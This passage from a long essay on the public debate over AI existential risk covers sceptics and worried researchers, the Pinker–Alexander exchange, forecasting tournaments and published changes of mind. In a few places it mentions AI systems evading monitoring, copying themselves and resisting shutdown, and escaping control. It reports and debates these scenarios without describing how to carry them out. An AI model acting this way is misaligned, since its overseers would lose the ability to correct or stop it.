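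They also answer the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compared safety research on superintelligence to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. They point to the many papers safety researchers have published, but the number of papers doesn't show that any of the work will suit the machines people eventually build. Their stronger reply is that AI is already in use, so engineers have something to test.

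### Sceptics and "denialists"

Yampolskiy classifies the critics as well as their objections. He defines AI risk denial as dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts a scientific consensus. He compares it to climate change denial, which he blames for dangerous delays by governments. The label would be useful if the comparison held, because treating a settled question as open can delay urgent action.

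But the consensus Yampolskiy means is the AI safety community's. People often enter that field because they already think AI is dangerous, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among climate scientists, who can check their theories against temperature records. He partly concedes this. He says "skepticism" is a reasonable word for doubts about future superintelligence, since nobody can test such a system yet, and he calls the sceptics very smart and ethical. Yet he introduces their arguments by stressing the need to understand the mindset of "denialists".

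He describes six types of sceptic: people with no training in AI safety, experts in the wrong part of AI, professional sceptics such as Shermer, people who haven't read the literature, people who attack a weak version of the argument, and people with money or status at stake. Thorstad, who disputes one step in the argument, would probably count as untrained. A researcher who sorts critics this way could easily overlook a critic who has found a real mistake.

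Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy go further and sort objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved". Their headings, such as "Crux of Time Illusion" and "Something is Impossible Illusion", label objections as mistaken before describing them. The section on time cites Rohin Shah, himself an AI safety researcher, for saying there was a 90% chance that things would go well by default. That leaves about a 10% chance of things going badly, close to the estimate that made Hubinger known as an alarming voice in 2026. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also promise to reveal critics' motives, but later say they can't in good faith comment on whether a sceptic has an ulterior motive.

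Safety researchers had some reason to be impatient. Yampolskiy lists dozens of critics' insults, including "AI weenies", "technopanic", "nerd Apocalypse" and "paranoid". Alexander was still complaining about "paranoid" five years later, when he challenged Pinker.

### Answering point by point

A researcher can instead answer a single critic claim by claim. In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *Technology Review* in response to Ray Kurzweil, who expected machine intelligence to transform civilisation by about 2045. Allen and Greaves argued that this would take much better software as well as faster computers, and that writing the software would require a deep scientific understanding of human thought. They expected a "complexity brake" to slow progress towards that understanding, because the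 more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step.

Kurzweil replied within days. He answered the claim that software improves slowly by citing a standard planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Better processors made the solution about 1,000 times faster and better algorithms another 43,000 times, for a total speedup of 43 million times. He also disputed the claim that the brain was too complicated, arguing that its design had to fit into the human genome, which he put at about 50 million bytes after compression.

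The main advantage of replying with figures is that readers can check them. The figures did not settle the dispute, because progress on a well-defined planning problem is weak evidence of progress on thought in general, and a short description of a brain could still be very hard to work out. Kurzweil also began by saying that Allen didn't appear to have read his book, which, even if true, did not answer the complexity brake argument.

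People who reply point by point also tend to accept the critic's choice of subject. Much of the 2011 exchange was about how soon scientists would understand the brain, but the language models that came later did not depend on that understanding.

Émile Torres used the same method in a detailed critique of one section of the chapter on existential threats in Pinker's *Enlightenment Now*. Torres wrote that almost every paragraph contained at least one misleading claim, false assertion, problematic quotation or selective use of evidence. Torres also said that Pinker's overall contribution to culture had been positive. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Critique of Existential Threats chapter in Enlightenment Now* admired the effort to trace quotations to their sources. But the commenter thought the essay lacked the warmth to work in public, and suggested that Pinker might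 be open to a better discussion if it started well.

Torres's criticism became harsher. Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019) quotes the end of an article in which Torres urged readers to look for "hidden — or perhaps intentionally concealed — errors" in the book. Even a long list of errors found by checking the book against its sources would not show that the author concealed them, because that requires evidence of what the author knew.

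### Telling a story

Critics often say that the danger is too vague to assess. Scenarios such as "AI 2027" respond by giving dates and mechanisms, so readers can say exactly where they stop believing the story. But every added detail makes the whole story less likely. Suppose there is a 20% chance of catastrophe from AI, and a scenario describes one with ten details, each 70% likely given the catastrophe and the details before it. The chance that events match the story is 0.2 × 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A critic who proved that this exact story won't happen would therefore rule out only a small part of the risk.

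Readers may still remember the strangest detail and judge the argument by it. Pinker opened his November 2026 essay with the passage in which the AI releases biological weapons and then sends drones after survivors in bunkers and submarines. Quoting a passage the authors chose to publish was fair, but treating their argument as if it depended on the submarines would not be.

### Alexander and Pinker, September to November 2026

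By September 2026 the debate had become heated. Mowshowitz, in *AI #185: Preference Cascade*, wrote that people were finally admitting they thought AI might kill everyone, and that Coxon's resignation had greatly accelerated this. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, described a backlash that included long Twitter threads "exposing" people who warned about AI, and argued that industry insiders and political groups were helping to spread them.

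On 20 September Alexander told Pinker on X that he had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should defend his position against someone who would push back. Alexander offered to debate "anywhere, anytime", and said in a follow-up post that he had never debated in public. He also accused Pinker of saying, or boosting others who said, that people feared AI because they were male, that their unconventional lifestyles made them untrustworthy, and that they should be laughed out of the room.

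Pinker declined the challenge in an open letter on 26 September, comparing it to a duel and saying he would "delope", or fire his pistol into the ground to end the conflict. He called formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He said they force a complicated question into two sides, reward clever put-downs and depend on who is in the audience. He had taken part in only one, alongside the writer Matt Ridley, and recalled that their opponent Malcolm Gladwell opened by calling his hair effeminate. He added that rationalists who like bets should bet on verifiable predictions, not on persuading an audience.

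He also apologised for any offence he had caused and called Alexander's integrity inspiring. He said he had never called Alexander paranoid, and that Alexander was taking criticism of an idea personally. Then he set out four arguments and invited a reply.

Alexander replied on 6 October, apologising for the podcasters and debating societies who had pestered Pinker to accept. He agreed that live debates were bad for finding the truth, but said finding the truth had never been his purpose. He considered Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and wanted to read it aloud to him on a stage, asking "Really? *Really?*" after each sentence. He promised to answer Pinker's four arguments first and impugn his honour afterwards.

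Pinker published a much longer essay on 23 November, with an estimated reading time of 52 minutes. He took its title from Tom Lehrer's 1959 song about nuclear war and headed its first part "Really? Really?" Four days later the literary scholar Hollis Robbins scored the exchange in a satire in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand. Robbins gave Pinker two and a half points and Alexander one, after deducting half a point from Pinker for needing "fifty pages" to say that intelligence is a mechanism.

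Robbins's serious point behind the joke is that the two men agree on more than they admit. She says both think AI is dangerous, both want regulation and neither wants a ban. Their agreement on regulation is less useful than it sounds, because someone who puts the risk of extinction at 25% will want much stricter rules than someone who finds the idea preposterous. Her claim about a ban is also doubtful, because she later reports that Alexander sees two possible futures, one in which alignment research succeeds and one in which minds smarter than ours are permanently banned. She is more persuasive when she says that the public sees "a frightened man and a calm man" and has little idea what they are arguing about.

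### On a stage or on paper

Pinker has the better case against a staged debate if the purpose is to find out who is right, as Alexander concedes. Alexander supports debate as a means of accountability. A famous professor can call other people's fears preposterous in front of a large audience and never face a follow-up question, but on stage he can't choose which points to answer or take a month to reply.

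Even in person, critics and researchers do not always answer each other's arguments. The mathematician Olle Häggström met Pinker at an event shortly before *Enlightenment Now* came out. Häggström (2019) recalls explaining the difference between instrumental and final goals to forestall an objection that Pinker raised minutes later anyway. Häggström later called the book's chapter on existential threats "jam-packed with bad scholarship".

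Written argument lets people check sources and correct themselves, but it is slow and readers may see only one side. Alexander and Pinker took nine weeks to get from the challenge to the final essay. On the day Robbins gave her verdict, Pinker was the guest on Shermer's podcast. Shermer had long been sceptical of doomsday scenarios, and no opponent was listed. The delay probably did little harm because no decision was waiting for the result, though someone who expects disaster within a few years may find this pace intolerable. If a legislature were about to vote on a pause, a hearing at which Alexander and Pinker had to answer questions would be more useful than another pair of essays.

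The email debate of 2022 avoided some of these problems. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Aaronson recalls that Alexander, Marcus, Ernest Davis and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter also took part. The sceptics were generally more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. The participants could challenge each other quickly without an audience voting, and Pinker's doubt that larger models would stop making such blunders was a prediction that people could check.

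Hanania published his emails with Pinker in *Pinker on alignment and intelligence* and said that conversations with Pinker and Robin Hanson had shifted his views quite a bit. He knew both men before he looked into the question, so the arguments he heard may have been one-sided.

### Criticising ideas, people and groups

Pinker says he attacks ideas and not people. He mostly keeps to that rule in his letter to Alexander, but some of his earlier writing mixes the two. In the 2023 passage that Marginal Revolution reprinted, he accused the people worried about AI of sharing "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. He said those communities had "jumped the shark" when they moved from preventing malaria to planning for a galaxy full of digital minds. It is fair to criticize a habit of reasoning if the critic shows where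 it leads to mistakes, but group membership has no bearing on whether an argument is sound.

Alexander is one of the best-known rationalist writers, so he could reasonably feel that this was about him even though Pinker didn't name him. Pinker's 2015 remark about imagining AI "along female lines" also partly supports the complaint about men. But Alexander's accusation combines what Pinker wrote with what he "boosted", and a person who shares a post doesn't necessarily endorse every insult in it. Alexander's case would have been stronger if he had quoted each statement and said who made it.

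Alexander's own attack was openly personal. To his credit, he separated it from his answers to Pinker's arguments, so a reader can accept the answers and ignore the talk of honour. He said that confronting Pinker with his own words would be "viscerally satisfying", which is a weak justification. A defender could argue more convincingly that if AI may kill everyone, a public intellectual who carelessly tells people to relax is doing serious harm, and that politeness would hide that harm.

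Both sides can use that defence. The subtitle of Pinker's letter says that "doomerism may be counterproductive", and someone who thinks needless alarm will delay medicines could also claim that lives depend on winning the argument. High stakes make it more important to get the answer right, but they don't show which side is entitled to be rude. They also make harshness more harmful, because an angry reply may drive away people whose help would be needed if the danger is real.

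Marcus rejected Coxon's claim but defended him against false attacks. When someone described Coxon as an entry-level employee, Marcus pointed out that Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. This correction didn't weaken Marcus's argument, since Coxon's seniority doesn't affect whether a machine will kill everyone.

Ridicule is harder to judge, because a joke can contain an argument. When Pinker compared Alexander's estimate of the odds of extinction with Marco Rubio's chances of winning a nomination, he made readers notice how large the estimate was. Alexander's jokes about duels made a long letter easier to read. But ridicule can also keep people from speaking. If Mowshowitz is right that many people had hidden their fears until September 2026, some of them may have been afraid of sounding foolish, and the public would not have known how common those fears were.

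Moral condemnation can have the same effect, because anyone still undecided then risks looking wicked to one side or the other. According to Robbins, Pinker called concern for the suffering of machines "depraved", while Alexander compared people who dismiss it to surgeons who once operated on infants without anaesthetic.

### Quoting old predictions

Alexander confronted Pinker with doubts about AI progress that Pinker had expressed in 2019, 2022 and 2023. This was a fair test, because people who comment on the future rarely have to answer for earlier mistakes, and their smaller predictions are some of the best evidence of their judgement.

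The test works only if the quotation includes the speaker's qualifications. Alexander summarised Pinker as finding it implausible, at each stage, that AI would get more intelligent than it already was, but Pinker's 2022 answer about blunders began with "Perhaps".

Pinker made a similar mistake in November. Right after giving Alexander's odds of extinction, he noted that Alexander had set no dates, but that "AI 2027" had called 2027 the most likely year, which was then about six weeks away. A reader could easily conclude that "AI 2027" had predicted everyone would die in 2027. In the scenario, the killing comes in mid-2030, as the passage at the top of Pinker's essay says. He did add that the median dates were somewhat later.

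Fair quotation of past predictions would give the exact words, the date and the event predicted, and would include predictions that turned out to be right. Someone trying to prevent a disaster is tempted to quote only the failed ones, since they do the most damage to an opponent's credibility.

### Saying what the other side thinks

The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommended that critics first restate an opponent's position so well that the opponent thanks them for it. He credited the idea to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. Neither Pinker nor Alexander quite did this, although Alexander came closer by quoting Pinker's first argument in full before answering it.

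Pinker wrote that his opponents treat superintelligence as "perfect omniscience", a summary they would reject. Alexander replied that his own argument did not require anything so strong. Readers had complained about this before. In the comments on the Alignment Forum copy of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, one admirer of Pinker's books was sad that he had argued about AI for years without showing familiarity with instrumental convergence. Another asked whether there were any good, widely shared introductions to such ideas, which puts some of the blame on the researchers.

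Alexander can state a view he despises in terms its supporters could accept. In his October essay on corporate motives, he summarised the hype theory as the belief that an AI smart enough to kill all humans must be smart enough to do a company's ordinary work.

In *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, Freitas-Groff (2018) took a gentler approach. He agreed with Pinker that money spent on an imaginary danger would be wasted, but pointed out that this assumes the danger is imaginary. He granted that the risk might be small and that AI could do humanity a lot of good, but argued that a reasonable person who knew the strongest case for AI safety would still want to spend at least a modest amount on it. Asking for so little made it easier for sceptics to agree. But a modest amount may be far too little if Alexander's estimate is right, and readers who see only this milder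 argument may not realise that some researchers are asking for a halt.

Restating an argument carefully takes time and can make a bad argument look better than it is, but it helps people find what they disagree about. Robbins came close to doing this for Pinker and Alexander. She reports that Pinker sees AI's reliance on human-supplied chips and electricity as insurance against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand over control themselves. Both men could accept that description. It turns part of their quarrel about the nature of intelligence into a question people can answer by observation, which is what companies and governments will let machines run.

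## Does argument change anyone's mind?

Pinker and Alexander disagreed about as much after nine weeks of essays as when they began. But each was defending a reputation in front of a large audience, which makes it hard to admit a mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict rare and distant events, has twice given people who disagreed about AI weeks or months to work on the question together.

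### Four months of trying to persuade

From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants estimated the dangers to humanity from AI, nuclear war, disease and other causes. Some were specialists in those subjects, and others were superforecasters. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that the plan was to combine the specialists' knowledge with the superforecasters' judgement and offer prizes, so that the two groups would settle on good estimates.

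Specialists and superforecasters in a forecasting tournament did not materially change each other's minds, even though they had incentives to share their best arguments, according to the journal version of the study, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) also reported "minimal convergence of beliefs" over the tournament. The median specialist put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*.

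Alexander suspected the tournament had been a poor test. He thought many participants were new to the arguments about AI and had to consider them alongside a dozen other questions. By the time he wrote this, the institute had already run a second project that gave AI much more attention.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

The second project was an adversarial collaboration, meaning joint research by people who disagree, to find what would settle the matter. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people with strongly opposed views. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The worried group were all specialists, recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

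The two groups read, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31. In this exercise, "existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
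| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance that AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life miserable within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Estimates for 2100 barely changed, and argument didn't cause all of the change. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

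Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain why they still disagreed. Dennett recommends summarising an opponent's arguments this way, and Pinker and Alexander never quite managed it.

The groups could at least identify where they disagreed. They had different expectations about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. These disagreements correspond closely to the four premises of the argument for catastrophe, and moderate differences on all four can produce an enormous difference in the final probability. Giving each premise a 67% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, results in a 20% chance of catastrophe, while giving each 18.6% results in 0.12%.

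The last two rows of the table show that the sceptics did expect trouble from AI, but mainly expected it to come much later. The study's definition also makes them look less worried than they were, since it leaves out a future in which people survive comfortably but have permanently lost control. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

The underlying disagreement was about what to treat as normal. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Cowen and Alexander had much the same dispute over reference classes. Like Pinker, the sceptics also put less trust in arguments with several steps, and that distrust is hard to change by argument.

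### What would change their minds

Each group proposed questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would shift opinions about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A "yes" would worry the sceptics, who were unmoved by theory but said they would respond to a demonstration, and a "no" would reassure the others. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

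One of their examples shows why the effect is so small. A sceptic puts the risk at 1% and thinks there is a one in five chance that some warning sign will appear. Her estimate rises to 3.37% if it appears and falls to 0.41% if it doesn't. She is open to evidence, but even a warning sign that more than triples her estimate would leave it far below 20%.

Evidence that both sides accept can even widen the gap between their estimates. Suppose they learn something that is three times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. The sceptics should raise their estimate from 0.12% to 0.36%, and the worried group should raise theirs from 20% to 43%. Both groups would have reasoned correctly, but the gap in percentage points would have more than doubled. To raise the sceptics' estimate to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as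 if it isn't.

Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this has more to do with information than conformity, because when someone whose reasoning you trust changes their mind, they have probably learned something surprising.

### People who are new to the argument

The institute chose those 22 people because they already held strong views. Most members of the public do not, and a small study from 2026 suggests that argument affects them more. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard in March based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had gathered beforehand, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers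 that 89 people gave before and after:

| How much they had heard of the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This was hardly a neutral experiment. The speaker helped write the paper, and the audience had chosen to come to a talk with an alarming title. Before the talk, their median estimate was around 50%, ten times the median among AI researchers, although their question included the assumption that companies would face little outside interference. Some may have felt they ought to give a higher number afterwards. The drop among experts comes from just two people.

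Still, the pattern makes sense, because an argument is new evidence only to someone who hasn't heard it. That also limits what the result can show, because the newcomers who became more worried and more confident after about an hour might have moved just as far in the other direction after a good talk by a sceptic.

### How the forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists had done about equally well overall. However, language models scored far higher than participants expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and superforecasters had underestimated them most, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. On average, superforecasters had given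 the AI progress that occurred a 9.7% chance, and specialists had given it 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki.

The superforecasters' error about a mathematics test is weak evidence that they are also wrong about extinction, because nearly all of the disagreement over extinction was about what happens once very capable AI exists. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration thought such AI was 90% likely by 2100. Dividing their 0.12% risk estimate by 0.9 gives roughly 0.13% as the risk they saw if it arrives. Convincing them that it will arrive would therefore raise their estimate by only a hundredth of a percentage point. The same calculation gives about 23% for the worried group.

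The sceptics relied partly on the assumption that the world changes slowly, but AI has changed faster than they expected. Faster progress also leaves less time to make AI safe. A sceptic who argued in 2023 that change would be slow and would leave time for safety work should now give a higher estimate of the risk. One who mainly thought that killing everyone would be too difficult has less reason to change.

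The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its forecasts are also old. Since 2025 the institute has run monthly surveys to track what experts and the public believe about AI and why (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The second round, held in August and September 2025, asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). An AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem about a year later, so researchers can already score those answers.

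According to Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, experts on the panel gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI outperforms people at software engineering and makes major medical breakthroughs by itself. The economists in Karger's later survey gave rapid progress a 14% chance, though the published descriptions of the two scenarios differ.

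Summaries of these surveys also need careful reading. After the fifth round, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputed the institute's account of when superforecasters expected AI to beat them at forecasting. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' work, but it pointed readers to the institute's full report, which it said gave a very different account from the blog post.

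The eighth round, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), may be the most useful for measuring changes of mind. It repeated a question for the first time, asking again how AI would affect society by 2040.

### Noah Smith and the chatbots

Surveys are better at showing how far opinions move than why, and people who explain their views at length can fill some of that gap. In March 2023 the economics blogger Noah Smith published *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* on his blog, Noahpinion. He listed six ways humanity might die out quickly, including nuclear war and extermination by robots, and saw no plausible way for a chatbot to cause any of them, because it only produced text, and only when asked. A reader objected that safety researchers were afraid of what such rapid progress would lead to, not of chatbots themselves.

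Three years later, in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, Smith was much more worried. He thought he had been right about the chatbots of 2023, but had missed the fact that computer code is a language too. A system that can learn English can also learn to write software, and then carry out long tasks by itself. His main fear is now engineered pandemics. He still thinks an army of robots is some way off, and he expects an AI advanced enough to control the physical world to prefer peaceful coexistence. (He blamed the gloomy tone of another recent post on his rabbit, which had been ill.)

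Smith described how his estimates had changed in an interview with the podcast host Liron Shapira, *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*. He had earlier put the chance of extinction at 0.1%, and thought he might have put the chance of civilisation collapsing at 1%. His new figure was about 10%, mostly for a collapse with survivors. The tenfold rise was therefore in the chance of collapse, and he never gave a new figure for extinction alone. When Shapira suggested 5% for a collapse from which nobody could recover, Smith said he didn't know enough to offer a useful number.

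Smith's 10% estimate came partly from AI models. They began at 1.5%, and he "badgered" them with further considerations until they reached 10%. He also noticed that answers in a 2023 survey had clustered around zero and 10%. An estimate that rises because the questioner keeps pushing is poor evidence, and he might have got a lower one by pushing the other way.

He says he changed his mind mainly because of new AI capabilities. Until he saw what agents could do, he had not realised how long they could obediently pursue a person's goal, including a murderous one. Other people's forecasts also drew his attention to dangers he had neglected. The argument about superintelligence did not persuade him in 2023 or in 2026, and he thinks Yudkowsky's followers have made it harder to warn politicians about anything.

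Smith overstated his case when he told Shapira that policymakers never take drastic action against something that has never happened. The United States banned most spray cans that used ozone-destroying gases in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. But the events of September 2026 fit a weaker version of his claim. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith (2026) points out that Coxon said little that other departing researchers hadn't already said. He isn't sure why people listened this time, but suggests that the Navier–Stokes solution, the attack on Hugging Face or AI's obvious improvement had prepared them. Amodei also said the attack had made him more worried, as had the prospect of AI improving itself without human help.

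### Dwarkesh Patel and the mathematicians

Early in 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says he had spent three months debating the question, but he gives special weight to how fast AI had improved at mathematics. Models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and in 2026 one solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. He also cites METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because of AI.

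Patel also had to show that what holds in mathematics holds in AI research. Toby Ord had observed that AI could prove things but showed very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel replies that AI companies hardly need those skills. He argues that they want methods that make models better, whether or not anyone understands why, so patiently trying thousands of ideas should work even better than it does in mathematics. This is plausible, but the models in Epoch AI's tests that month tended to rely on their first attempts.

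Patel changed his mind about AI timelines, which bear on premise 1 and on how much time people have under premise 4. Someone can expect superintelligence by 2030 and still expect it to be friendly.

Two weeks later he hosted a debate between Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he says they agreed far more than he had expected. Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, and Erdil gave about 20%. Both thought even 20% was high enough to demand a serious plan. They also had an important disagreement about how well future AIs would treat people, and whether the good behaviour of today's models is much evidence of that. As in the adversarial collaboration, better forecasts of capability would not have settled this disagreement.

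### People who relaxed or stayed put

Some people have become less worried. In *My AI vibes are shifting*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum reported lowering their estimate of the risk from about 5% to about 1%. The writer's reasons included growing public dislike of AI, revenue spread among many companies, which would make them easier for governments to control, and forecasts that seemed to be pushing general AI further into the future. Most of these reasons are observations about events, and none addresses the argument about goals and training. The point about forecasts has not held up, as Patel's change shows. The writer had spent about half an hour on the list, which also included several reasons for more worry, and a commenter asked why it should add up to a fivefold drop.

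The blogger Nicholas Decker did not change his mind after Coxon's resignation. In November, Decker (2026) wrote in *Three Points About AI Safety* that he could see no realistic way for AI to kill everyone before late 2029 at the earliest. He takes the longer-term risk seriously, though, and describes how an AI might evade the systems monitoring it. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, but he says his views are independent.

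*My P(doom) is 17.42%*, another forum post, describes a year in which nothing substantially changed the writer's estimate. The writer had seen AI systems escape control, but was mildly encouraged that companies and officials then took an interest in preventing it. Months before the Hugging Face attack, Smith had similarly told Shapira that misbehaving agents lowered his estimate, because society gets a warning while the damage is still small. Amodei, however, cited the attack as a reason to be more worried. People who disagree about AI can apparently draw opposite lessons from the same kind of incident, so events may not lead them to agree any faster than arguments do.

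### Who announces a change of mind?

Prominent people rarely change their minds about AI risk in public, which is why Shapira called Smith's interview "breaking news." Published conversions are a biased sample, because people who become alarmed have a reason to tell others, while people who stop worrying may lose interest in the subject. Suppose 100 commentators become more worried and 100 become less worried. If half of the first group and a tenth of the second write about it, readers will see 50 people becoming more worried and ten becoming less worried, even though overall opinion has not changed.

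The reasons people give may be unreliable too. People do sometimes credit argument for changing their minds. Hanania says conversations with Pinker and Robin Hanson shifted his views, and Gowers now thinks his old objections were elementary. But people reconstruct their reasons afterwards. When Shapira asked Smith what figure he would have given a year earlier, Smith answered "probably about ten percent", which was his new figure. He then explained that this was what he would have said if he had known how agents would turn out.

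Researchers can avoid much of this by recording people's estimates and reasons before anything happens, then asking everyone again, including those who have nothing new to announce. The institute's panel now does some of this, but the questions it has repeated so far are about AI's effects on society, not extinction specifically.
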